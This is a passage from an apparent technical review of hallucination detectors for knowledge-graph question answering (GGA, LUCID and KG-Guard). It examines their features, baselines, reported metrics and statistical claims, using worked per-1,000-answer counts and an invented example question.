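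GGA doesn't have this problem because its models write their own answers, but the reasoning behind the control still applies. Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag a result as a likely artefact if the detector's AUC is within 0.05 of the text-only score. By that standard, a surface-only score of 0.79 on Llama-2 would put the contribution of PRD and SAS in doubt. A small gap would mean that measuring these internal signals brings little practical benefit. The signals could still contain information about hallucination, since two detectors can perform equally well for different reasons.

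### How strong the baselines are

Li and colleagues compared the full detector with six simpler ones. F1 here is for the hallucinated class.

| Detector | What it measures | AUC, Llama-2 | F1, Llama-2 | AUC, Qwen2.5 | F1, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | how improbable the text is | 0.458 | 0.256 | 0.494 | 0.109 |
| Token confidence | average probability of the likeliest token | 0.502 | 0.202 | 0.497 | 0.108 |
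| Maximum token probability | highest token probability in the response | 0.500 | 0.296 (printed) | 0.442 | 0.130 |
| BERTScore | similarity of two texts, token by token | 0.637 | 0.274 | 0.487 | 0.112 |
| Embedding divergence | distance between the vectors of two texts | 0.691 | 0.296 | 0.490 | 0.113 |
| NLI contradiction | whether one text contradicts another | 0.574 | 0.257 (printed) | 0.504 | 0.115 |
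| GGA | PRD, SAS and surface features | 0.834 | 0.539 | 0.853 | 0.461 |

GGA leads by a large margin on both models, but the comparison is less demanding than it looks. GGA's scores here differ slightly from those in the ablation, perhaps because they come from a separate training run.

BERTScore, embedding divergence and NLI contradiction each compare the model's answer with a second text, which is the gold answer according to the paper's main text but the question according to its appendix. With the gold answer, these detectors would have information that is unavailable in ordinary use, and they should do very well, because the labels also come from comparing answers with gold answers. Their low scores suggest that the appendix is right. In that case, the test is close to meaningless for NLI contradiction, because a question such as "Who directed Harbour Lights?" makes no claim that the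 answer "Tom Vale" could contradict.

The confidence measures may not have had a fair test either. The appendix gives a maximum input length of 64 tokens for the baselines, and 20 triples take up more than that. If the limit applied to these measures, the model's probabilities were computed without the full set of facts. The software also capped maximum token probability at 0.95. A model that copies a name from the prompt often assigns it a higher probability than that, so many answers may have received exactly the same score, which would explain an AUC of 0.5000.

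Two F1 values in the Llama-2 results don't match the precision and recall printed beside them. Maximum token probability has a precision of 0.132 and a recall of 0.440, which give an F1 of 0.203, but the printed value is 0.296. That value would make it the best baseline by F1, although its AUC is at chance. NLI contradiction has a precision of 0.151 and a recall of 0.367, which give an F1 of 0.214, but the printed value is 0.257. The recall is probably the misprint in this case, since a recall of 0.85 would produce the printed F1. Neither error affects the ranking of GGA.

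The baseline scores also seem to come from samples much smaller than the full test set of 9,947 questions. The share of hallucinated answers in each test can be calculated from the reported precision, recall, F1 for hallucinated answers, and average of the F1 scores for both classes. For GGA on Llama-2, the share is 7.2 percent, the same as the t-tests imply. For most of the baselines on Llama-2, it is 12.9 percent, and their scores fit a sample of 1,500 answers with 193 hallucinated. On Qwen2.5, most of the baseline scores fit a sample of 500 answers with 31 hallucinated.

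With only 31 hallucinated answers, an AUC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.1, so the Qwen2.5 results are too imprecise to rank the baselines. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.117, and only maximum token probability beats that, at 0.130. However, the mismatch in the share of hallucinated answers helps the baselines on Llama-2 rather than GGA, because a higher share raises F1.

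A more serious imbalance is that each baseline used a single score, while GGA also used the surface features. Adding the same features to perplexity or embedding divergence would have made the comparison fairer. Without surface features, PRD and SAS together score 0.657 on Llama-2, slightly below the 0.691 for embedding divergence, though the gap could be sampling error. On Qwen2.5, they score 0.673, higher than every baseline.

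### What the detector would catch in 1,000 answers

On Llama-2, 56.3 percent of the answers GGA flags are hallucinated, and it catches 51.7 percent of all hallucinated answers. On Qwen2.5, the figures are 39.7 and 54.8 percent. The table converts these percentages into numbers of answers. It includes two base rates for Llama-2 because the results imply about 7 percent for GGA and about 13 percent for the baselines. For Qwen2.5, both are close to 6 percent.

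| Detector and model | Hallucinated | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGA, Llama-2, 7% | 70 | 36 | 34 | 28 |
| GGA, Llama-2, 13% | 130 | 67 | 63 | 52 |
| Embedding divergence, Llama-2, 13% | 130 | 84 | 46 | 356 |
| GGA, Qwen2.5, 6% | 60 | 33 | 27 | 50 |
| NLI contradiction, Qwen2.5, 6% | 60 | 45 | 15 | 670 |

GGA is clearly more usable than the best baseline on both models. On Llama-2, it flags 64 of every 1,000 answers, and more than half of those are real hallucinations. But it misses about half of the hallucinations, which is too many for a system that has to be reliable without human checks.

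When 6 percent of answers are hallucinated, the GGA detector makes 77 mistakes per 1,000 answers on Qwen2.5, while a rule that never flags anything makes 60. GGA is therefore the better choice only if missing a hallucination is worse than raising a false alarm, which it usually is.

These counts also depend on the base rate, and hallucinations are often much more common in the wider literature. Zhu and colleagues found them in almost 30 percent of answers. If GGA kept the recall and false alarm rate it had on Llama-2 at a base rate of 7 percent, then out of 1,000 answers with a 30 percent base rate it would catch 155 hallucinations, miss 145 and raise 21 false alarms. Nearly 90 percent of its flags would be right, but it would miss four times as many hallucinations as at 7 percent. A user might then prefer a lower threshold. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which covers a different detector based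 on hidden states, also cautions that anyone with a different base rate must set their own threshold.

### The case for explanations and one-step questions

Li and colleagues think GGA's main advantage is that it can show why an answer is likely to be hallucinated, as well as whether it is. PRD shows where the model's attention went, and SAS shows how well the answer matches the retrieved facts, while perplexity shows neither. For example, if an answer has a low SAS, a developer might suspect that the model failed to carry the facts through to its final layers, and look there first.

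The results support this only in part. Much of GGA's accuracy depends on the surface features, so GGA may flag an answer because of its commas or length, which explains nothing about the model's reasoning. Li and colleagues say they chose XGBoost partly because it can estimate how much each feature matters, but they don't publish the estimates. PRD is also hard to use as an explanation when a high value goes with more hallucinations in one half of the data and fewer in the other.

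They defend using one-step questions by arguing that a controlled setting makes the signals easier to interpret. With one link between question and answer, it is clear which triples the model needed, and always supplying those triples rules out retrieval errors. These choices are reasonable for a first study.

Li and colleagues' experiments measure only correlations, although they write that the setting can establish "clear causal relationships" between internal mechanisms and hallucinations. To test causation, they would have to change the model's attention or hidden states and check whether its answers change, as Sun and colleagues attempted for ReDeEP. Li and colleagues also leave multi-step questions to future work, though these would be a better test of the shortcut hypothesis.

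## Running a graph neural network over attention to the triples

GGA condenses the model's attention into one number per answer, path reliance (PRD), and needs the gold answer to compute it. Zhu and colleagues' detector, LUCID, keeps the attention from each layer and head separate and attaches it to the retrieved subgraph. A graph neural network, which updates each node's vector by combining it with its neighbours' vectors, then estimates the probability that the response contains a hallucination. LUCID does not need the gold answer for any of these steps, so it can check answers to new questions, but it must be trained on labelled responses.

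### From attention weights to a probability

The calculation has six steps:

1. For each entity in the subgraph, average the attention weights from all response tokens to all tokens of the entity's name. Do this separately for every layer and head.
2. Do the same for each relation.
3. Turn the question and each relation's name into vectors with a small separate language model, and compute their cosine similarity.
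4. Treat entities as nodes and relations as edges. Attach the averages to both, and add the similarity to the edges.
5. Pass messages along the edges with a two-layer graph neural network.
6. Add up the final node vectors and convert the total into a probability.

For an entity *e*, layer *l* and head *h*, the average in step 1 is

*x*(*e*, *l*, *h*) = (1 / (|*T*| × |*A*|)) × Σ *α*(*a*, *t*, *l*, *h*)

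where *T* is the set of the entity's tokens in the prompt, *A* is the set of response tokens, and the sum covers every pair of the two. The answering model, Qwen2.5-7B, has 28 layers with 28 heads each, so every entity gets 784 numbers and every relation gets 785, including its similarity to the question.

In step 5, each layer of the network updates each node *v* as follows:

*h*ₖ(*v*) = MLPₖ( *h*ₖ₋₁(*v*) + Σ ReLU[ *h*ₖ₋₁(*u*) + *x*(*u*, *v*) ] )

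Here *h*₀(*v*) is the node's own list of averages, *x*(*u*, *v*) holds the features of the edge from *u* to *v*, and the sum runs over all nodes *u* with an edge to *v*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and MLP is a small neural network with learned weights. This design is called GINE. The final probability is *p* = σ(*W* × Σ *h*₂(*v*) + *b*), where *W* and *b* are also learned and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

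As written, the update formula adds vectors of different lengths, since node vectors have 784 numbers and edge vectors have 785. The software presumably converts the edge vectors to 784 numbers first.

### One update on the Harbour Lights graph

Suppose the question is "Who directed Harbour Lights?" and the model wrongly answers "Tom Vale". This example uses invented numbers and a model with one layer and one attention head to keep the arithmetic short. Each vector therefore has two entries, the average attention and the similarity to the question, which is 0 for nodes.

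| Receiving node | Its own vector | Film's vector | Edge and its vector | Sum passed to the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | (0.03, 0) | (0.02, 0) | directed_by (0.04, 0.60) | (0.09, 0.60) |
| Tom Vale | (0.30, 0) | (0.02, 0) | starred_actor (0.10, 0.20) | (0.42, 0.20) |
| 2001 | (0.01, 0) | (0.02, 0) | release_year (0.01, 0.10) | (0.04, 0.10) |

Before the update, the vector for Tom Vale encodes only that the model attended to him. Afterwards it also encodes that the relation leading to him has little to do with the question. The model attended little to Ana Ruiz, although the relation leading to her is relevant. If training responses with this combination are often hallucinated, the MLP can learn to raise its predicted probability of hallucination. PRD can't represent the combination because it doesn't use the meaning of the relations.

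The graph neural network's input features don't identify the entity the model named. The network has to infer it from the attention, which works only if the model attends strongly to a name in the prompt while writing it. If the model produces "Nina Holt" from memory, no node represents the answer, and the only clue is an unusual pattern of attention to the graph.

Adding up the node vectors in step 6 also makes the total depend on how many entities the subgraph contains. LUCID may therefore learn to predict hallucinations partly from the subgraph's size. The published comparisons don't include a detector that uses only subgraph size, which would be a useful control.

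### Results on nine test sets

Zhu and colleagues trained LUCID on responses to ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) from a framework called Readi. In Readi, the model drafts a chain of relations and edits it if the graph contains no such chain. They tested LUCID on GrailQA, WebQSP and the English part of QALD-10, a set of complex questions. They ran each benchmark under Readi and two other frameworks, ToG (Think-on-Graph) and StructGPT. In ToG, the model searches the graph step by step, and in StructGPT it reads the graph through special interfaces.

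The table gives the AUC for LUCID, for the best of its 15 baselines on each test set, and for both versions of ReDeEP, the detector for retrieved text described earlier. SelfCheckGPT samples several responses and measures how well they agree, using either textual similarity (BERTScore) or a model that detects contradictions (NLI).

| Framework and benchmark | LUCID | Best baseline | ReDeEP, chunks | ReDeEP, tokens |
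|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readi, GrailQA | 0.805 | 0.820 (TruLens) | 0.791 | 0.785 |
| Readi, WebQSP | 0.791 | 0.764 (TruLens) | 0.749 | 0.649 |
| Readi, QALD-10 | 0.762 | 0.753 (ReDeEP, chunks) | 0.753 | 0.658 |
| ToG, GrailQA | 0.771 | 0.760 (SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore) | 0.754 | 0.736 |
| ToG, WebQSP | 0.737 | 0.719 (ReDeEP, chunks) | 0.719 | 0.714 |
| ToG, QALD-10 | 0.783 | 0.764 (ReDeEP, chunks) | 0.764 | 0.680 |
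| StructGPT, GrailQA | 0.796 | 0.795 (SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore) | 0.787 | 0.753 |
| StructGPT, WebQSP | 0.721 | 0.726 (asking a language model) | 0.613 | 0.526 |
| StructGPT, QALD-10 | 0.812 | 0.813 (SelfCheckGPT, NLI) | 0.803 | 0.646 |

LUCID has the highest AUC on six of the nine test sets. TruLens beats it on GrailQA under Readi. Under StructGPT, a language model asked to judge the response beats it on WebQSP, and the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT beats it slightly on QALD-10. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless claim that LUCID performs best on every framework and dataset. This is true of their summary score, the average of accuracy, AUC and the correlation with the labels, on which LUCID leads by 0.008 to 0.022.

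There may be a fourth exception in the results for LettuceDetect, a detector trained on retrieved text. Its AUC on WebQSP under StructGPT is 0.242, far worse than chance, yet its correlation with the hallucination labels is positive. These figures are hard to reconcile unless they come from different scores or the ranking was accidentally reversed. If the ranking was reversed, the correct AUC would be 0.758, above LUCID's 0.721.

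LUCID's main strength is that it ranks first or close to first on every test set, while the best baseline changes from one set to the next. Its average AUC is 0.775, compared with 0.748 for the next best method, the chunk version of ReDeEP.

ReDeEP does surprisingly well for a method designed for prose. Each test set here contains one benchmark and one framework, so mixing tasks can't inflate its score as it did on RAGTruth. The chunk version, which doesn't use the answering model's hidden states, beats the token version on all nine test sets, by an average of 0.065.

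The comparison gives LUCID an advantage because LUCID is trained directly on labelled answers from a knowledge graph, while most of the baselines are not. None of the baselines is a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states, which would be a serious competitor. When Dubanowska and colleagues compared ReDeEP with a logistic regression on text, the regression scored 0.700 to ReDeEP's 0.585 on SQuAD with Llama-3-8B, and 0.806 to 0.574 on Dolly with Llama-2-7B.

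The WebQSP results also need some caution because CWQ builds on WebQSP queries, so a training question could be an extended version of a test question. LUCID never receives entity names, which limits what it can memorise, but similar questions may produce similar attention patterns. Zhu and colleagues don't describe a check for such overlap.

### Accuracy, significance and speed

LUCID's accuracy averages 72.6 percent and ranges from 66.3 to 78.8 percent. On average, 29.65 percent of the responses were hallucinated, so labeling every response truthful would give about 70 percent accuracy. Zhu and colleagues don't include a baseline that always predicts the more common label, although Sawczyn and colleagues do for KG-Guard.

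LUCID can still be useful, because the simple rule catches no hallucinations. Under the normal-distribution assumption used earlier for GGA, a detector with an AUC of 0.775 can catch about 70 percent of hallucinated responses while wrongly flagging about 30 percent of truthful ones. If 300 of 1,000 responses were hallucinated, it would catch about 210 of them and wrongly flag about 210 truthful ones. About half of its flags would be wrong, which is tolerable if a flag triggers a second check but not if it blocks the answer.

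The accuracy figures use the threshold that maximises √(TPR × (1 − FPR)), where TPR is the share of hallucinated responses flagged and FPR is the share of truthful ones flagged. Zhu and colleagues don't say which responses they used to find this threshold. If they used the test responses, the accuracy is somewhat too high, but the AUC is unaffected.

An asterisk marks many of LUCID's scores as better than the best baseline "at the 99% significance level", but the paper doesn't name the test. The claim is hard to believe for QALD-10, where LUCID's small leads over ReDeEP in accuracy have asterisks under both Readi and StructGPT. The printed accuracies fit a test set of 205 responses under Readi, of which LUCID classified 147 correctly and ReDeEP 143. Under StructGPT, they fit 268 responses, of which LUCID classified 202 correctly and ReDeEP 200.

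McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two detectors on the same responses, considers only the responses that exactly one of them classified correctly. Even if LUCID had been right in all of those cases, a lead of four responses would give a *p*-value of 0.125 in the exact version of the test, and a lead of two would give 0.5. The asterisks indicate a *p*-value below 0.01, so they must come from some other test. They may come from comparing repeated training runs, which would show that the lead doesn't depend on the random start of training, but not that it would hold for new questions.

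Zhu and colleagues also report an average inference time of 0.04 milliseconds per sample. That is plausible for a small graph network processing many graphs at once, but it almost certainly excludes the time needed to extract the attention weights. Standard software stores the full attention matrix, which has one entry for each pair of tokens. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) report in *FlashAttention with Statistics* that the matrices of a single layer with 32 heads take about a gigabyte for 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes for 16,000 to 32,000. This helps explain why Zhu and colleagues ran out of memory in some runs.

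Volodichev and colleagues avoid storing the matrix by computing summaries of it while the model runs, or just afterwards. For a 785-token response in an input of about 7,200 tokens, their method added 53 milliseconds and 23 megabytes to a run of Qwen3-8B on a powerful data-centre chip, compared with 501 milliseconds and 2.1 gigabytes for the usual approach. One of their summaries is the total attention that each prompt token receives from the response, which is all LUCID needs for its averages. So LUCID could probably handle the large subgraphs that Zhu and colleagues had to exclude, but extracting its features would still take far longer than 0.04 milliseconds.

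### Attention or hidden states?

Zhu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of LUCID to measure what each contributes. Removing the similarity between relations and question lowered performance moderately, and replacing the attention averages with random numbers lowered it much more. Scores from the model's hidden layers did only slightly better than the random numbers. LUCID's signal therefore seems to come mostly from attention, with almost none from the hidden layers.

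The graph structure also matters, since an ordinary neural network that ignores the links did worse than every graph network Zhu and colleagues tried. Two layers worked best, and performance dropped sharply with four or five. They think LUCID gains most under Readi because Readi retrieves denser subgraphs, which have more links for message passing to use. But by their summary score, LUCID's largest relative lead over the best baseline is on QALD-10 under ToG, where 98 percent of the subgraphs are sparse. A simpler explanation for the strong results under Readi is that the training responses also came from Readi.

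Attention ranked above hidden layers here, but in GGA the score based on hidden states, semantic alignment (SAS), clearly beat the one based on attention, PRD. Both studies used models of about 7 billion parameters with triples in the prompt, so the conflict needs an explanation.

The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is how each study built its features. Both studies averaged the signal that performed worse, so neither tested that signal fairly. PRD averages attention over all layers and heads, which removes the differences between heads that LUCID preserves. The hidden-layer scores in LUCID's ablation are also averages and discard most of what a hidden state contains, whereas SAS compares whole hidden states with whole triples.

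Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* that averaging the heads makes detection worse. They took an existing score based on each token's attention to itself and first averaged it over the heads of one layer, then gave the separate values for each head to a logistic regression instead. On questions about films, using layer 32, the AUC rose from 0.615 to 0.730. Part of the gain may come from training, since the averaged score was not trained.

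The type of task could also matter. Frasca and colleagues built CHARM, a graph neural network in which every token is a node and attention weights form the links. They ran it with attention alone and with hidden states added, and compared both versions with simple classifiers on hidden states. The table shows the AUC, with the classifier's best layer in the second column.

| Task | Hidden states, simple classifier | CHARM, attention | CHARM, attention and hidden states |
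|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.722 |
| News summaries | 0.713 | 0.754 | 0.709 |
| Film questions from memory | 0.770 | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Resolving pronouns despite gender stereotypes | 0.766 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
| Arithmetic | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.808 |

When the prompt contained the facts, as in the first two rows, CHARM worked best with attention alone, and adding hidden states made it worse. This fits LUCID's result but can't explain GGA's, because GGA's prompts always contain the needed facts.

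The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, either. Volodichev and colleagues had small models read a context and another model's answer, then trained detectors on the small models' internal signals. Across three benchmarks and four model sizes, detectors using 64 hidden-state features had a higher F1 than those using seven attention features in 10 of 12 cases. Adding attention features to a detector that already used the model's other signals significantly improved F1 in half of the cases and never significantly lowered it, so the two kinds of signal seem to overlap only partly.

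GGA also trains and tests on questions from the same benchmark, while LUCID uses different ones. *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden states fit the training task better but attention can transfer better. A classifier on Llama-2-7B's hidden states, trained on answers to questions, reached an AUC of 0.945 on held-out data from the same dataset, but only 0.625 and 0.629 on two sets of summaries. A classifier that used each head's total attention to the passage fell from 0.799 to 0.670 and 0.710. LUCID's use of different benchmarks may therefore favour attention. But the advantage depends on the attention feature. A classifier that used the lookback ratio and was trained on summaries scored close to chance on questions (0.523 and 0.521).

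The labels also differ. LUCID's labels count false statements in the reasoning as well as wrong answers, and these statements may show up in the attention even when the final answer is right. GGA's data contains no retrieval failures, which might show up in the attention if the model searches the triples without finding the needed information. Nobody has tested either idea. Settling the conflict would require training the same classifier on the same knowledge graph answers, once with attention from each head and once with full hidden states.

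### Sending suspect answers to a larger model

Zhu and colleagues also tested LUCID as a way to decide when to use a larger model. Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, answers every question on a local graphics card. If LUCID gives the response a high probability of hallucination, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, answers the question again through a paid service. On average over the nine test sets, this cost 55.4 percent less than using the large model for every question, and exact-match accuracy was only 0.9 percentage points lower. The savings count only the fees for the large model, not the cost of running the small one or LUCID.

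Some of this result would occur with any method of choosing questions, since sending a random half of them to the larger model would capture about half of its advantage. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods that choose which model should answer a question, therefore uses random choice as a lower bound. Zhu and colleagues do not report a comparison with random choice.

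Their figures allow a rough estimate of how well the system would score if it chose questions for the large model at random. On GrailQA under Readi, the small model scores 69.2 percent and the large one 77.0 percent. The mixed system scores 76.3 percent at 35 percent of the cost of using the large model alone. If every question costs about the same, that amount would cover the large model on a random 35 percent of questions, which would give 69.2 + 0.35 × 7.8, or about 71.9 percent.

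The large model leads by an average of 8.2 points across all nine test sets. LUCID's selection recovers 7.4 of those points, about twice the roughly 3.7 that random selection would recover at the same cost. It recovers this much partly because it leaves alone some right answers that the larger model would have replaced with wrong ones.

A harder test would be to select questions with a simpler signal, such as perplexity or SelfCheckGPT. In *LLMRouterBench*, a method that mainly groups similar questions performed about as well as the leading methods that train neural networks. On several of LUCID's test sets, a baseline ranks responses almost as well as LUCID does, so it might provide much of the same saving without access to the model's attention.

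## Detecting wrong answers from the graph alone

GGA and LUCID need the model's attention weights or hidden states. KG-Guard, the detector built by Sawczyn and colleagues, needs only the question, the retrieved subgraph and the entities the model returned. If it works as well as detectors that use internal signals, those signals may not be worth collecting. KG-Guard does well on three benchmarks, but some of its success seems to come from recognising hard questions rather than checking answers.

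### How KG-Guard scores an answer

The calculation has five steps:

1. Turn the question and the name of every entity and relation into vectors of 1,024 numbers, using a separate text encoder.
2. Extend each entity's vector with two marks, which show whether the question mentions the entity and whether the model returned it as an answer.
3. Add an extra node for the question and link it in both directions to the topic entities.
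4. Pass messages along the links with a two-layer graph neural network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.
5. For each returned entity, combine its final vector *h* with the question's vector *z* and compute the probability that the entity is a wrong answer.

The last step is *p* = σ(MLP[*h*, *z*]), with MLP and σ as defined for LUCID.

Suppose the question is "Who directed Harbour Lights?" and the model returns Tom Vale. In the first layer, the film's node receives the question. In the second layer, Vale's node receives the film's updated vector along the starred_actor link. The final vector for Vale's node can then reflect both the request for a director and Vale's role as an actor in the film.

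With only two layers, no information from the film reaches an answer three links away, although step 5 still supplies the question. Linking the question node to every entity shortens these distances. This raised F1 from 87.4 to 88.4 on CWQ, which has more complex questions, but lowered it slightly on WebQSP.

KG-Guard is also cheap to run. It has about 358 million parameters including the text encoder, and only 2.5 million of them need training.

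KG-Guard scores each entity separately, so when a question has several answers, it can flag a wrong one and keep the others. But it can't detect missing answers, and the model returns an average of only 3.0 answers per WebQSP test question, compared with 10.2 gold answers. KG-Guard also can't score "unknown" because it isn't an entity, so the tests exclude the 37.8 percent of CWQ questions to which the model answered "unknown".

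### How it compares

Sawczyn and colleagues compared KG-Guard with three other kinds of detector on answers from Llama-4-Scout, a model with 109 billion parameters.

One method adapts the sampling approach of *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) to graphs. The model answers the question again 5 or 10 times, and an entity's score is the share of those answers that omit it. If 8 of 10 answers include Tom Vale, his score is 0.2. A mistake that the model repeats every time scores 0, so the method misses it.

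Another is RoBERTa, a text model trained on the same labels as KG-Guard, which reads the question, answer and triples as one string. The third kind is a language model acting as a judge, either Llama-4-Scout itself or GPT-5-mini. In the results below, the judges also receive the answering model's explanation and the triples it cited.

The table gives F1 for the hallucinated class, with two controls at the bottom. The question-only control is a version of KG-Guard without the graph.

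| Detector | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| RoBERTa | 63.7 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 10 samples | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama-4-Scout as judge | 41.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| Question only | 70.8 | 83.0 | 81.7 |
| Always "hallucinated" | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

KG-Guard has a large lead on WebQSP, but RoBERTa is 0.3 points ahead of it on CWQ and SelfCheckGPT is 1.2 points ahead on PUGG. These last two gaps are too small to mean much. F1 scores calculated from KG-Guard's reported precision and recall are about 83.1, 88.0 and 85.1, up to 1.1 points higher than the reported ones. The difference may arise because the software averaged F1 over batches of answers instead of computing it once over all of them.

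RoBERTa's result on CWQ suggests that a graph neural network isn't essential when there is enough training data. CWQ has nearly four times as many labelled answers for training as WebQSP and six times as many as PUGG. On WebQSP, RoBERTa's accuracy had a standard deviation of 20.5 points across three training runs, so at least one run probably failed.

None of these detectors uses internal signals, because Sawczyn and colleagues wanted methods that work with models available only as a service. The results show that a detector can do well without such signals, but not whether the signals would improve it. Adding LUCID's attention averages to KG-Guard's nodes would be a simple way to test this.

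### What the question alone gives away

The question-only control gives every answer to a question the same score, so it can't distinguish between two answers to the same question, such as Ana Ruiz and Tom Vale. Any success it has must come from predicting which questions the system gets wrong. It beats always answering "hallucinated" by 4.9 points on WebQSP but does slightly worse than that on CWQ and PUGG.

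A detector can predict some errors from the question by learning which kinds of question cause retrieval to fail. The published retrieval and refusal rates imply that the subgraph contained no gold answer for about 27 percent of the questions the model answered on WebQSP, 43 percent on CWQ and 40 percent on PUGG. Every answer to such a question counts as hallucinated, so the detector can label these answers correctly without examining them.

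Outside knowledge graphs, too, a model's errors can be predicted without looking inside the model. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained a classifier to predict Llama-3-8B's errors from the question text alone. Its AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. They point to several shortcuts: some topics are harder for the model, yes/no questions are easy to get right by chance, and some gold answers are incomplete. On ParaRel, a dataset of factual questions, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.58 when the test questions covered topics absent from training.

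KG-Guard's training and test questions come from the same benchmark, so it could depend on similar shortcuts. Removing the graph lowers performance by 11.4 points on WebQSP, 4.6 on CWQ and 2.0 on PUGG, so the graph clearly helps. But this doesn't prove that KG-Guard checks whether the right relation leads to the answer.

Sawczyn and colleagues also tried a graph neural network called GraphSAGE, which ignored the names of the relations. It couldn't distinguish directed_by from starred_actor, but it still scored 79.2 on WebQSP, 86.5 on CWQ and 83.6 on PUGG. It may have used simpler clues, such as whether an entity's name suits the question (a year can't be a director) or how many entities the model returned. The networks also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of relation names. A more direct test would be to swap the relation names on the triples for Ruiz and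 Vale and see whether their scores change.

### Why F1 hides the differences

If a fraction *b* of answers are hallucinated, always answering "hallucinated" gives an F1 of 2*b* / (1 + *b*), which is why that rule does so well on CWQ and PUGG. A detector can have a lower F1 than this rule and still be much more useful.

GPT-5-mini is a good example. The table converts the reported precision and recall into counts per 1,000 answers.

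| Benchmark | Hallucinated | Truthful | KG-Guard: caught | KG-Guard: false alarms | GPT-5-mini: caught | GPT-5-mini: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 491 | 509 | 399 | 71 | 222 | 38 |
| CWQ | 717 | 283 | 647 | 107 | 550 | 38 |
| PUGG | 716 | 284 | 669 | 188 | 508 | 26 |

On PUGG, KG-Guard flags about two-thirds of the truthful answers at its default threshold, while GPT-5-mini flags fewer than a tenth. KG-Guard still has the higher F1 because it misses fewer hallucinations. Someone who wants to block hallucinations without losing many truthful answers might prefer GPT-5-mini here, or raise KG-Guard's threshold.

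The area under the precision-recall curve is more informative than F1 because it summarises precision across all levels of recall instead of depending on one threshold. A detector that gives every answer the same score gets an area equal to the base rate. KG-Guard's area is 94.2 on CWQ and 90.0 on PUGG, compared with base rates of 71.7 and 71.6. Its lead over always answering "hallucinated" is 22.5 and 18.4 points by this measure, but only 3.9 and 0.8 points by F1. On WebQSP, its area is 91.4, compared with a base rate of 49.1.

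Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend precision-recall curves for unbalanced data, mainly with rare positive cases in mind. Here the positive cases are hallucinations, which are common on CWQ and PUGG, so even a detector that guesses at random gets a large area under the curve.

The measure is also unfair to the judges because they answer only yes or no. GPT-5-mini's reported areas match what a single point on the curve would give, so they can't measure how well it would rank answers if it gave graded scores.

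### Where sampling and judges do better

SelfCheckGPT's area on WebQSP is 52.8, barely above the base rate, probably because many of these questions have many correct answers. If a film has ten actors and the model names three of them in each sample, a correct actor will be missing from most samples and look like a hallucination.

SelfCheckGPT did better on the human-labelled responses that Zhu and colleagues used to test LUCID. The version that looks for contradictions had an average AUC of 0.734 over the nine test sets, compared with 0.775 for LUCID. Asking a language model to judge the response gave 0.640. TruLens, which also relies on a language model's rating, reached 0.727.

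The ranking of judges also depends on the system that produces the answers. Sawczyn and colleagues also tested answers from G-Retriever, which fine-tunes a language model on each benchmark to pick answers from the same subgraphs. Given only the question, the subgraph and the answers, GPT-5-mini beat KG-Guard on all three benchmarks, with F1 scores of 85.9, 88.4 and 90.5 against 77.4, 86.4 and 86.9. When it judged Llama-4-Scout's answers with the same information, it scored only 55.9 on WebQSP.

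Errors in the gold answers may explain part of that jump. Llama-4-Scout may return true answers that are missing from the gold set. A good judge accepts these answers, but they are labeled as hallucinated. A model fine-tuned on the benchmark probably returns fewer such answers. G-Retriever's mistakes may also be easier to spot. Whatever the cause, KG-Guard's advantage over judges doesn't hold for every system, and stronger judges than these two might do even better.

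KG-Guard was more consistent when only the answering model changed. With answers from two smaller models, Gemma 4 E4B and GPT OSS 20B, it had the best F1 in five of six cases. But it had to be retrained for each model, so these results don't show that one trained detector works for several models.

### Calibration and training labels

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Sawczyn and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the detector's verdicts into ten groups by confidence:

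ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*acc*ₖ − *conf*ₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of verdicts in group *k*, *N* is the total number of verdicts, *acc*ₖ is the share of verdicts in group *k* that are right, and *conf*ₖ is the average confidence in that group. If KG-Guard's average confidence in a group of verdicts is 90 percent and 82 percent of them are right, the gap is 0.08.

The overall calibration error was 0.023 on CWQ, 0.045 on PUGG and 0.084 on WebQSP, where KG-Guard was somewhat overconfident. These are good results, but calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. A detector that gave every CWQ answer a 71.7 percent chance of being hallucinated, which is the actual rate, would have zero error but couldn't separate hallucinated answers from correct ones.

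KG-Guard's training labels come from checking the model's answers. An alternative is to train the same network to find correct answers among all the entities in a subgraph, then flag any returned entity that it classifies as incorrect. This training needs only the benchmark's gold answers, so the question-answering system doesn't have to be run first. The table compares the two approaches with equal amounts of training data and the same balance of correct and incorrect entities.

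| Benchmark | F1, the model's answers | F1, gold answers only | Area, the model's answers | Area, gold answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 82.0 | 81.4 | 91.4 | 90.6 |
| CWQ | 87.4 | 81.7 | 94.2 | 92.5 |
| PUGG | 84.3 | 71.3 | 90.0 | 85.4 |

Training on the model's answers works better, probably because its wrong answers are plausible. Many incorrect entities in a subgraph are easy to rule out, such as the year 2001 for a question about a director. But on CWQ and PUGG, the differences in area under the curve are much smaller than the differences in F1, so a better threshold might recover much of the lost F1.

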